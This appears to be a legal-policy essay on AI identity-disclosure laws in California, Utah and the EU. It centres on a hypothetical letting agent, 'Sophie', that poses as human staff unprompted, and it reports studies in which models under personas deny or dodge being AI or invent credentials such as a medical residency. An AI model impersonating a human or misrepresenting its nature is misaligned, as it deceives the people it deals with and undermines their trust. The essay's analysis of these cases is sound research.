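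Automation alone doesn't hide that person's intent. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, discusses the prosecution of Michael Coscia for "spoofing", placing orders to move a price and then cancelling them. Coscia's programs traded faster than any human could follow, but their programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", and this testimony helped convict Coscia. The manager in the ordered case is easier to catch because she gave her instruction in plain English and the software probably stored it.

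In the unplanned case, her only instruction was to fill the viewing slots. She didn't intend to mislead anyone by wanting full slots, just as a manager who gives a salesman a target hasn't told him to lie. If she wrote "do whatever gets replies", she may have been reckless about what the agent would do, but SB 1001 requires more than recklessness.

#### Toleration and wilful blindness

The manager who reads the summary and does nothing is closer to having the required intent. American tort law treats people as intending a result if they know their actions are certain, or substantially certain, to produce it. A court that applied this definition to a disclosure law could find that she intended every deception after she read the summary. That finding would be hard to reach under SB 1001 because the law also requires a *purpose* of knowingly deceiving people about the content of the communication.

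Not reading the summaries might not protect her. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Bathaee gives the example of a trader whose AI keeps placing and cancelling orders. If the trader suspects spoofing and chooses not to monitor the system, a court may treat him as knowing about the spoofing.

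Wilful blindness requires suspicion, however. A manager who never imagined that a scheduling agent would pose as a colleague is careless at most, and so is one who doesn't monitor the agent because monitoring costs money. Wilful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, so it would not be enough where a prosecutor has to prove purpose.

#### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Singapore's courts have looked to the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades made by software with no human watching. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange cut off market price data. B2C2's program then used a backup price its programmer had set, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to customers whose positions the exchange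 was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and would never knowingly have paid such a price. This argument required the seller to have known about the mistake or, on a broader version of the doctrine, that the seller should have known. No one at B2C2 was thinking about these trades when they happened, so the court considered the programmer's state of mind. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, it asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won by four judges to one.

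The trial judge had looked only at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period to when each contract was formed. This would help in the tolerated case, since what people learn while a program is running can count against them.

But the reasoning depends on the kind of software involved. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority relied on the fact that such algorithms generally do only what their programmers set them to do. Commenting on the trial decision, the law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) thought the case might have been much harder if the computer had chosen its own price limits. The unplanned case resembles that hypothetical, because the software company's programmers built an agent for thousands of businesses and had no idea what it would say to flat-hunters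 in one town.

*Quoine* is also an awkward precedent for relying on the programmer's state of mind to supply the missing intent, because the company that ran the algorithm kept the money on the ground that its programmer was innocent. Lord Mance dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be undone because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have realised that something had gone badly wrong, an approach much closer to a reasonable-person test.

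#### Borrowing an employee's intent

A company has no mind of its own, so courts often attribute an employee's state of mind to it. Bathaee traces the idea to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that if a waiter sells bad wine, the customer can sue the tavern owner, because the owner gave a general command to sell wine even though he never ordered that sale. Early courts struggled to extend this to deliberate wrongs, because the employee's malice was not the employer's. Modern American law makes employers liable for these too, if the employee acted within the scope of the job.

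Suppose a junior employee, hoping for a bonus, had told the software to pose as a human. In a civil case, the agency might well be liable for his deception, even though the manager knew nothing about it. In the unplanned case, the software poses as a human without being told to, so there is no employee whose intent can be attributed to the agency.

Kingsley Napley quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts used to identifying a corporation's governing mind would be able to do the same for machines. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a corporation's governing mind is a human director or manager, and a court won't find a human inside an AI agent.

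### The case for judging agents by objective standards

Two Yale law professors would stop looking. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs act on behalf of people, much as employees and other legal agents do, but without having intentions as humans have them. If liability depends on intention, then people could avoid it by using AI. They propose two familiar legal techniques to prevent this:

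- Courts could ascribe an intention, by presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Courts could disregard intention and hold people to a standard of conduct. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, those who design, maintain and use an AI program would instead have to take reasonable care.

In the unplanned case, a court would rely mainly on the presumption. People will foreseeably believe an email signed "Sophie, lettings team", so the court would presume that the agent intended them to believe it. This is close to a reasonable-person test, since the only real dispute would be about what flat-hunters would foreseeably think. The second technique would require a court to decide whether a careful agency would have told the agent to disclose and would have read a sample of its emails. An agency that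 had done both would probably escape liability, so this is a negligence rule rather than strict liability.

Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This is hard to dispute, because otherwise the agency would be liable for the junior employee's scheme but could avoid liability by replacing him with software that produced the same scheme by itself.

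Ayres and Balkin's answer to the free-speech argument for intent requirements is less convincing. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof of a guilty state of mind before the state could punish someone for online threats, partly because speakers who aren't sure what the law prohibits will censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. That is true, but a person pays the penalty. The poet with an unlabelled poetry bot can still be frightened into shutting it down, even if she wrote none of the poems herself.

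Ayres and Balkin partly accept this when they discuss defamation. If a person prompts a language model and publishes the result, they would apply the ordinary rules to her, with some qualifications, because she has intentions. Their argument therefore works better against the agency, which wants an AI to do an employee's job, than against the poet, who is making something of her own.

#### Bathaee on opaque systems

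In 2018, Bathaee, a lawyer with a computer-science degree, reached a similar view of intent from different reasoning. He argued that courts often infer people's intent from the tools they made. For example, someone who writes a program for breaking into computers presumably wants to break into them. This inference fails if the system learns its own methods and nobody can work out how.

He imagined a trading system with access to live prices, news and a Twitter account. It starts reposting news articles before and after its trades, and it makes money. Then a share price collapses and investors sue, claiming that the system reposted falsehoods to manipulate the market. The designer can honestly say that he doesn't know what part the reposts played, and examining the system may not reveal this either. The investors can prove what the system did, but not that any human intended it.

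Bathaee distinguished between "strong" black boxes, which nobody can understand even afterwards, and "weak" ones, which investigators can probe for a rough idea of what influenced the result. He thought intent tests might still work to a limited extent for weak ones.

He preferred a sliding scale to replacing intent requirements with strict liability. In his view, strict liability makes sense only if a developer can foresee the harm well enough to take precautions or buy the right insurance. He also worried that large companies could survive unpredictable liability while new ones would not dare to enter the market. On his scale, ordinary intent tests apply if a human closely supervises an AI system and can understand it. As the system becomes more autonomous and opaque, liability depends increasingly on whether the testing, monitoring and deployment were reasonable. Broad liability without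 fault would be reserved for dangerous settings such as medical procedures, so it would not cover sending emails about flats.

His objection to strict liability is weaker against a disclosure duty than against liability for a market crash. Nobody can list all the ways a trading system might do damage, but a missing notice is a single known failure that the agency can guard against before the agent sends its first email. The objection is still a good one for what happens later, when a flat-hunter phrases a question oddly or the agent opens an account on a website the agency never considered.

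### Inferring an agent's intention from its behaviour

Ayres and Balkin, like Bathaee, assume that an AI system has no intention of its own for a court to find. Some computer scientists have tried to define intention without relying on consciousness. Roughly, they say a system intends a result if it acts because the action will bring about that result, and would have acted differently otherwise.

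An investigator could test this by running a copy of the letting agent on the same task a thousand times, changing only whether the flat-hunters make it clear that they answer bots as readily as people, which they would do in half of the runs. If the agent stops calling itself a member of staff in those runs, it was probably relying on being mistaken for a human to get replies, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by intending to mislead. If it continues, the persona may just be a habit it picked up from the emails in its training data. Investigators can't run this experiment on a human letting manager, so in this respect an agent's intention might be easier to establish than a human's.

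The software company may have replaced the model by the time a case reaches court. The test also shows only what the agent tends to do, which doesn't explain why it wrote one particular email. Even a perfect test would establish only the agent's intention, while SB 1001 concerns the intention of the person using the agent.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always inferred legal intent from conduct and assigned it to someone. They propose a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Courts could then attribute that conduct to a human or a company without recognising the AI as a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the candidates could include developers, deployers, integrators and users.

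If courts accepted this, an intent rule could be enforced in the unplanned case, but it would no longer single out those who deserve blame, which was the main argument for requiring intent. The manager had no wish to mislead anyone and didn't know it was happening, yet the agency would be liable because of what its software "intended". For the people at the agency, that is liability without fault. A court would also still have to decide whether to hold the agency, the software company or the developer of the underlying model liable.

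#### What the agent's records can prove

A more modest defence of intent rules is that agents leave better records than people do. The operator's instructions are good evidence with any chatbot, but an agent's log can also contain every message it sent and every tool it used. Some agents also write out their reasoning as they go. In the tolerated case, the records may show when the manager opened the summary and what she did next.

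In the unplanned case, complete records would show that nobody ordered the conduct or knew about it. The records would clear the manager, and a defender of intent rules can reasonably call this the right result for someone who did nothing dishonest. So good records don't bring the unplanned case under an intent rule, but they make it easier to tell that case from the others.

A dishonest manager can imitate an innocent one. If she suspects that a human persona gets more replies, she can set an ambitious target, say nothing about disclosure, and have the logs deleted after a week. An intent rule rewards her for being vague. A lawmaker who wants to keep such a rule for agents should require operators to keep their instructions and logs, and perhaps let courts draw conclusions when these are missing. Logs should be read with some caution, because an AI system's written reasoning doesn't always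 match what produced its behaviour.

### What "person" means in SB 1001

SB 1001's definitions create a further problem with agents. The law classes an account as a bot based on posts that are "not the result of a person", but it defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships, governments and other legal entities, as well as human beings.

Read literally, these definitions could exclude almost every commercial bot. The letting agency is a company, so it is a person. It set up the agent, gave it a goal and paid for it, and the emails are in some sense the result of those actions, so Sophie would not be a bot. A court would almost certainly reject this reading because it would leave the law with almost nothing to regulate. It would probably read "the result of a person" as meaning that a human composed the message.

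The wording still causes trouble because evidence of intent can also suggest that the account is not a bot. To prove intent, a prosecutor wants to show that the manager was closely involved, for example that she invented Sophie's background and wrote her best lines. But the more of this the prosecutor proves, the more easily the manager can say that the posts were the result of a person. In an extreme version of the ordered case, where she scripted nearly every sentence, her intent is plain but the account may not count as a bot. The unplanned case has the opposite problem, since the agent is plainly a bot but nobody has the intent.

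AB 410, the unsuccessful 2025 bill, would have dealt with much of this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have replaced "person" with "human being" in the definition of a bot, so a company could no longer claim to be the source of the posts. The definition would also have covered posts that "are the result of generative artificial intelligence". The bill joined these two parts with "or", so an account whose words came from a language model could be a bot even if a human had written detailed instructions for it.

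This addition made Oakland Privacy worry about personhood for AI, because it listed posts by generative AI separately from posts that were not the result of a person. The change to "human being" weakens that objection, because nobody would read the definition as implying that a chatbot is a human being.

For agents, the more important amendment moved the duties from the bot to "a person who uses a bot to autonomously communicate", since a bot can't pay a penalty or appear in court. The bill's broad definition of "person" helps here because it makes the letting agency liable as a company, so nobody has to find the responsible employee.

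It is less clear whether the duty would have applied to the software company. The committee described the amendments as placing liability on those who "develop and deploy bots", but the text refers only to a person who uses one. A company that builds an agent and sells access to it doesn't obviously use it to communicate with flat-hunters. If the duty didn't apply to the company, the agency would be responsible for an agent whose design it might have no power to change.

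### Laws that rule out blaming the AI

Utah and California have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming their software. Under Utah's SB 226, a defendant accused of violating the state's consumer-protection statutes cannot argue in defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is broader. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

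The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) notes that there were no examples of defendants successfully using the argument legislators were guarding against. Its main illustration is a British Columbia case in which Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

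The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot's answers. Moffatt didn't have to prove that anyone at the airline meant to deceive him. The argument that the AI did it is therefore weak wherever the rule is objective, with or without a special clause.

Such a clause helps much less where a rule requires intent. A defendant raises a defence to escape liability, usually after the other side has proved its case, but intent is part of what the other side has to prove. In the unplanned case, the manager doesn't need the excuse that her agent acted by itself, because even if she says nothing, the prosecutor will have no evidence that she wanted to mislead anybody.

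Utah's law shows both effects. If a flat-hunter there asks "Are you a real person?" and the AI agent says yes, the agency has broken a duty that has no intent element, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the software. But Utah's general consumer law also lists deceptive acts that a business commits only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally". If the agent invents a discount on the credit check, the state still has to show that the agency knew about or intended the false claim, because the clause that stops the agency from blaming the software doesn't prove knowledge or intent.

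California's clause has other limits. It applies where the AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which doesn't fit well when the state sues over a missing disclosure. It also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence, but late amendments clarified that it would not.

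Foreseeability may become the main argument in negligence cases. An agency could accept responsibility for its agent but say that nobody could have predicted a scheduling tool would impersonate staff. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, opposes letting developers escape negligence claims merely because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. The defense is also becoming less believable, because by late 2026 enough agents had pretended to be people that a careful business should at least consider the possibility.

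A legislature that wanted an intent rule to cover the unplanned case would need a different kind of clause, such as one requiring courts to treat the person using an agent as intending to mislead if the agent's conduct would show that intent in a human. This would supply the missing intent, but it would also openly make the agency liable for something nobody there intended. It would then be simpler to drop the intent element for agents.

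### The EU's instructions for agents

The European Commission avoids the question of intent by telling providers how to build agents. Under paragraph 31 of its guidelines on Article 50, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Sophie would have to write something like "I am an AI agent acting for the letting agency".

The Commission recognises that a provider often can't predict when its agent will interact with a human. An agent that arranges viewings might write to a landlord's booking system, which no human reads, or to an address that turns out to belong to the landlord's secretary. If the provider can't reliably tell in advance, it should design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely, including humans who represent a company.

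The provider should build disclosure in "at the architecture level" as well as instructing the agent to disclose. For example, the software company could make its mail system add an AI notice, which the agent can't delete, to every outgoing email. Even if the agent discovered that human-sounding emails get more replies, recipients would still see the notice. This works only in channels that the provider controls. If the agent can open accounts elsewhere, the provider has to restrict that ability or rely on the agent to follow its instructions.

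The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system. Since the guidelines aren't binding, a provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but not whom it worked for could fairly argue that it had complied with the Act. The requirement is still sensible policy, because a flat-hunter who wants to complain about Sophie's emails needs to know whom Sophie works for.

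An agent might lie about whom it works for. The Commission suggests that agents should prove their identity where feasible, and mentions the EU's planned digital wallets, which could store electronic certificates of who an agent is and what it is authorized to do. A flat-hunter's email program might one day check such a certificate automatically.

### When nobody can find the operator

Certificates identify only operators willing to be identified. Someone can run an agent from a rented server under a false name, or start one and abandon it. In Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), an extract from a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan compares agents with the non-human entities that legal systems have recognised over two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Those entities all act through human officeholders, whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute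 and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it.

Suppose an AI agent whose operator can't be identified emails flat-hunters as "Sophie" from a fake agency and collects payments for credit checks that never arrive. If the disclosure law requires intent, a prosecutor has nobody whose purpose she could investigate. If it doesn't, she could prove the breach from the emails alone, but she would have nobody to fine. The companies that host the agent's email account and process its payments can still shut it down without knowing who runs it or what that person intended.

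## Does a rule without intent forbid too much?

A disclosure duty with no intent requirement can cover an AI agent that nobody told to pose as a human, but it can also cover a parcel company's help page, a poet, and a whistleblower who wanted to disguise her prose style. Lawyers call a rule overbroad when it covers much harmless or protected conduct along with its target. A legislature that drops the intent requirement has to find other ways to exempt such cases, and US courts may require some of these exemptions.

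### Exemptions and their loopholes

Suppose a law said only that anyone who uses software to communicate with people online must tell them that it is software. The table lists five kinds of harmless conduct that this law would cover. Each has a fairly obvious exemption, but people whose conduct is less harmless could use the same exemption.

| Harmless conduct | Exemption | Who else escapes |
|---|---|---|
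| A parcel company's help page shows answers that an employee wrote in advance | Cover only generative AI | A fraudster who sends prewritten messages |
| A shopkeeper in a fantasy game chats with players | Cover only systems that a reasonable person could take for human | A deployer whose bot fools only people who are easier to fool than average |
| A satirical account or poetry bot keeps its readers guessing | Cover only commerce and elections | Anyone who manipulates people for another reason, as the Zurich researchers did |
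| A whistleblower has a language model rewrite her complaint and posts it under an alias through a scheduling tool | Exempt posts whose content came from a human | An operator who types one line of instructions and claims the next thousand posts as her own |
| An AI drafts an email and an employee approves it | Exempt messages that a human reviews | A company that pays someone to click "approve" all day |

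The human-review exemption is probably the easiest to abuse. An employee who approves 600 of Sophie's emails an hour has six seconds for each, which is enough time to catch an obscenity but hardly makes the employee its author. A drafter could require the reviewer to read every message and be free to change it. But investigators would then need the agency's approval logs, and the rule would lose one advantage of a no-intent duty, which is that it can be enforced without the agency's files.

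A reasonable-person clause doesn't exempt every game. Some online games fill empty seats with software opponents that have human-sounding names, so players don't have to wait for a match. A reasonable player could believe these opponents were people. Few players of a free shooting game would mind, but someone playing poker for money would.

Limiting the rule to commerce and elections reduces its coverage the most, and singling out political speech creates a constitutional risk. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment on SB 1001 in the *Houston Law Review*, recommended widening the commercial half of that law so that the law need not expressly target political content. That would reduce the risk, but the law might then not cover a volunteer who runs bots for a candidate and sells nothing.

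### What AB 410 exempted

California's AB 410 began close to a bare duty to disclose. The version of 24 March 2025 applied to every bot, whatever its purpose, unless another law imposed a more detailed disclosure scheme. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) sets out amendments that limited the bill to autonomous bots that could pass for human. Those amendments exempted the fantasy shopkeeper and emails that staff approve.

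The committee compared AB 410's exemption for staff-approved messages with the one in AB 3030, a 2024 California law. AB 3030 requires no disclaimer on an AI-written message to a patient if a licensed or certified health-care provider has read or reviewed it. AB 410's exemption was looser because the bill didn't define "autonomously" or specify who had to check a message and how carefully.

The 3 April text also seems to have exempted scripted help pages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) describes the new definition as covering only accounts whose posts are substantially all generative AI output. The Assembly committee's draft had also covered posts that were "not the result of a human being", whatever software produced them.

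AB 410 was meant to strengthen SB 1001, but this exemption would apparently have legalised some of the conduct that prompted the original law. The bill apparently kept SB 1001's offence alongside the new duties, and both used the same definition of a bot. Someone who programs thousands of accounts to post prewritten lies about a candidate can commit that offence today, but under AB 410 those accounts would no longer have been bots. The bill could have avoided this by applying the narrower definition only to the new duties.

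A smaller change created another possible loophole. The March version of AB 410 exempted a *bot* that was subject to a stricter disclosure law, while the April version exempted the *person* using it. A company with one companion chatbot under a stricter law could have argued that its sales bots were exempt too. A court would probably have rejected this argument, but only by departing from the literal wording of the exemption.

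None of these amendments exempted the poet. If her bot used generative AI, ran by itself and sounded human, it still needed a notice and had to answer truthfully when a reader asked whether it was a bot. The same was true of satirical accounts. AB 410 therefore resolved the mundane cases of over-breadth but not the ones that raise free-speech questions.

### The constitutional tests for a compelled notice

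The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. New Hampshire, for example, could not force a driver to display the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. A disclosure law makes the letting agency say something it would otherwise leave out, so *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) treats these laws mainly as compelled speech.

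The kind of speech determines how closely a court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests, which run from the harshest to the most lenient:

1. Strict scrutiny is the default when the state dictates what someone must say. The state has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
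2. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. Lawyers call this the *Central Hudson* test.
3. The *Zauderer* test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws that get this test survive it.

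The third test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It reasoned that an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding a plain fact from customers, and it did not require Ohio to prove that he meant to mislead anyone.

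*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of the *Zauderer* test. California had required two notices from centres that discouraged pregnant women from having abortions. Licensed centres had to advertise state programmes that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice because it concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to state that they had no medical licence.

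The second notice is the better comparison for AI disclosure, since it stated a plain fact about the speaker. It also failed, even when the Court assumed that *Zauderer* applied. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the centres had to print the notice in their advertisements in as many as 13 languages. The Court observed that a billboard saying "Choose Life" would have needed 29 words of government text around it.

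"Sophie is an AI assistant" is much shorter than the notice at issue in *NIFLA*. The state would also have some evidence of a real problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a study of 1,000 people in which most could not tell a bot's social-media posts from a human's. The study doesn't prove that the mistake hurts anyone, but it is more evidence than California had in that case.

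A court would therefore probably uphold the notice requirement for the letting agency, because its emails advertise a service and the notice states a fact about that service. The poet sells nothing, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the requirement in her case, and the state would struggle to show a compelling interest in telling readers who wrote a poem. The museum chatbot falls between the two. AB 410 had a clause that would have let a court strike down one application of the law and keep the rest, so the law could still have applied to the agency even if the poet had won.

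A reasonable-person clause also helps the state defend the law in court. Some judges and businesses want to limit *Zauderer* to its original setting, disclosures that correct misleading commercial messages. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. If courts adopted it, a law requiring a notice for every bot would be hard to defend under *Zauderer*'s lenient test, but a law requiring one only where customers could take the bot for a person would still correct a likely mistake.

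*Zauderer* covers only disclosures, so it doesn't cover a ban on claiming to be human, which restricts speech. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, includes such a ban for companion chatbots that talk to minors, and its main requirements take effect in July 2027. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* objects to the law's wider rules on what chatbots may say, and argues that nobody would accept similar rules for books or films. This objection is stronger against the law's limit on "excessive" flattery than against the ban on claiming to be human. But the ban could still forbid a chatbot playing a detective in a teenager's story from saying "I'm only human". An exception for fiction that the user has plainly asked for would solve this, provided the chatbot stepped out of the story when the user sincerely asked what it was.

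### When must the state prove a guilty mind?

None of these tests depends on what the speaker intended. The constitutional argument for an intent element comes from other cases, in which the state punished people for what they said or sold.

*Smith v. California* (1959) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book in his shop, even if he didn't know what was in it. The Constitution did not protect obscene books, but the Supreme Court reversed the bookseller's conviction because booksellers facing such a rule would stock only books they had read, and customers would lose access to lawful books too. The Court didn't say exactly what mental element the city had to prove.

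Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and Colorado convicted him on the basis that a reasonable person would find them threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that he had been at least reckless about whether others would read the messages as threats.

*Counterman* supports SB 1001 less than it may seem, because the case requires only recklessness, a much lower standard than a purpose of deceiving people. It is also a problem for supporters of the middle position, Maine's reasonable-consumer law. The Court rejected an objective test for threats, so if the same reasoning applied to AI notices, Maine's law would be as vulnerable as a strict-liability law.

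These cases are a poor comparison for the letting agency's opening notice. The bookseller's safe course was to sell fewer books, but the agency can add a line to an email and Sophie can still write everything it wrote before. The agency also knows that Sophie is software, whereas a bookseller may not know what an unread book contains.

The comparison works better for the duty to answer truthfully. The agency can't read Sophie's answers in advance, much as the bookseller couldn't read his whole stock. If the law penalises the agency for one false answer no matter how careful it was, a cautious agency may stop Sophie from discussing anything but viewing times. That is a constitutional reason to add a due-diligence defence, although *Smith* left open whether such a defence would be enough if the defendant had to prove it.

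It also applies to the poet. If the label ruins her work, she can avoid liability only by taking the bot down, the kind of self-censorship that worried the Court in both cases. An intent element alone wouldn't reliably protect her, so she needs an exemption for art.

Arkansas required social-media platforms to ensure that they did not cause addiction in minors, including through "engagement with online bots that appear human" (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*, 2026). In 2026 a judge blocked the provision as too vague, partly because it made a platform strictly liable if a practice addicted a single child, even if reasonable care could not have revealed the risk. The ruling is only weak evidence against strict liability for a missing AI notice, because a company can check for a notice far more easily than it can predict whether a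 design will addict somebody.

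## What disclosure costs deployers and what it gives the people told

Putting a notice on a chatbot is cheap. The letting agency can add "I am an AI assistant" to the top of Sophie's emails in a few minutes. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) also describes the technical burden of such labels as low, but adds that compliance and enforcement still have costs because there may be no central platform to audit. If Sophie also answers the phone and replies through a messaging app, the agency needs three notices, one of them spoken.

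AB 410 would have required Sophie to answer truthfully when someone asks what she is, and the EU guidelines call for the same. Ensuring that she does is much harder, and how much harder depends on how often models disclose that they are AI.

### How often do models admit to being AI?

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six text models whether they were human or AI, using twenty wordings such as "Are you a human?" They varied the instructions that a business might give a model beforehand and collected 7,000 replies from each model. When the instructions described the model only as a "helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade the model to say it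 was AI, the rate fell below 1.5% for all six.

For a larger test from the same institute, *RealityTest* (2026), researchers showed 784 members of the public in 49 countries the start of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. The researchers then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models in five languages, and graded more than 1.7 million replies. Each model was playing a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, and had no instructions about disclosure. The text models disclosed between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%.

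Both tests count an evasive reply as a failure. If a flat-hunter asks Sophie whether she is real and Sophie replies "I'm here to help with viewings!", that is neither a lie nor a truthful answer. The failure rates therefore overstate how often models claim to be human, but they are a reasonable guide to how often a deployer would break a duty like AB 410's.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) a profession and asked less direct questions about their expertise, for example how they had acquired their knowledge. Across 19,200 replies, the models acknowledged being AI more than 99% of the time without a profession, but only 36.2% with one. Some models given the role of neurosurgeon described a medical school and a residency. A model that does this hasn't denied being AI when asked, so it might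 comply with a law that requires only truthful answers to direct questions, but it would still mislead a patient more than a human name alone would.

The table shows how much the deployer's instructions changed the results. The *RealityTest* figures cover only the three best models for text and the three best for speech.

| Test | Instructions to the model | Replies that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|
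| *RealityTest* | No role | 75–91% |
| *RealityTest* | A role, such as customer-service agent | 52–78% |
| *RealityTest* | "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |
| Diep | Neurosurgeon | 22.7% |
| Diep | Neurosurgeon, plus a general instruction to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| Diep | Neurosurgeon, plus "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
| Gausen and colleagues | A human character, plus a ban on saying it is AI | Below 1.5% |
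| Gausen and colleagues | The same, plus an instruction always to disclose AI when asked | Below 25% |

The lowest disclosure rates are the least troubling for supporters of strict liability, because a business that orders its chatbot to deny being AI has the intent that an intent rule requires and deserves no sympathy. The results for ordinary roles are more troubling, because the letting agency may have done nothing except keep the name Sophie. If 30 flat-hunters asked the chatbot outright whether it was a person, between about seven and fourteen would not get a clear answer, based on the rates the best models achieved when playing a role.

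If the agency can edit the instructions, it can improve those odds with little effort. It could describe Sophie to the model as an AI assistant. Diep's models disclosed 99.9% of the time when described that way. Or it could keep the character and add a sentence telling the model to be honest about what it is. That sentence raised disclosure by more than ten percentage points in 12 of Diep's 16 models, but lowered it by eight in one. The agency would have to test the sentence on its own model, and even then couldn't rely on it to override an earlier instruction from the software company to conceal that Sophie is an AI.

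Testing is also harder than it looks. In *RealityTest*, the phrasing of the question explained more of the variation between replies than the choice of model did. Even the best model answered some phrasings honestly less than half the time. Long conversations also changed the results, and knowing the model wasn't enough to predict the direction. Language made little difference, which helps an agency whose customers write in Spanish. But a deployer that gets honest answers to ten obvious questions has learned rather little. If a legislature allows a due-diligence defence for a chatbot's answers, it should say how varied the test questions have to be.

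In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time, which suggests that training can make a large difference. Some models released since the test may do better. Gausen and colleagues also recommend filters that recognise a question about identity and either trigger an honest answer or block an evasive one. Developers already use similar filters against harmful content, although unusual phrasing can get past them.

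### Who can do the work?

Three businesses are involved in providing Sophie: the developer of the language model, the software company that built the assistant on it, and the letting agency. Each can do different things about disclosure. The table is based on a typical product whose customers can change a few settings but can't see or alter the model.

| Task | Model developer | Software company | Letting agency |
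|---|---|---|---|
| Put a notice on every email | No | Yes | If it can edit the template |
| Change Sophie's name or character | No | Yes | Usually |
| Train the model to admit to being AI in any role | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Filter false answers before they go out | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Notice that customers are still confused | No | Seldom | Yes |

In the EU, Article 50(1) puts the duty on the software company, as the provider. The European Commission guidelines say the article doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and they only encourage model developers at other companies to help. So even in Europe, the business that owes the duty may be unable to train the model, the most useful step on the list. It can still choose a better model, and it can build the notice and the filter once for thousands of customers.

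American laws mostly put the duty to disclose on the deployer, such as a letting agency that uses a chatbot called Sophie. The agency might have four employees and operate under a law like AB 410. If a flat-hunter asks, "Am I talking to a real person?" and Sophie replies, "Of course!", the agency has broken the law, even though it didn't write the answer, can't retrain the model, and may not be allowed to read the instructions the software company gave it.

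Before buying, the agency could still have asked the software company how often Sophie admits to being AI when playing a lettings assistant, since the figure for the model without that role would be too high. It could also have changed the name, sent Sophie thirty awkward questions, and kept the answers. It could have asked for a contract that made the software company pay for any breach the agency couldn't prevent. But a four-person firm has little bargaining power and would probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract or go elsewhere.

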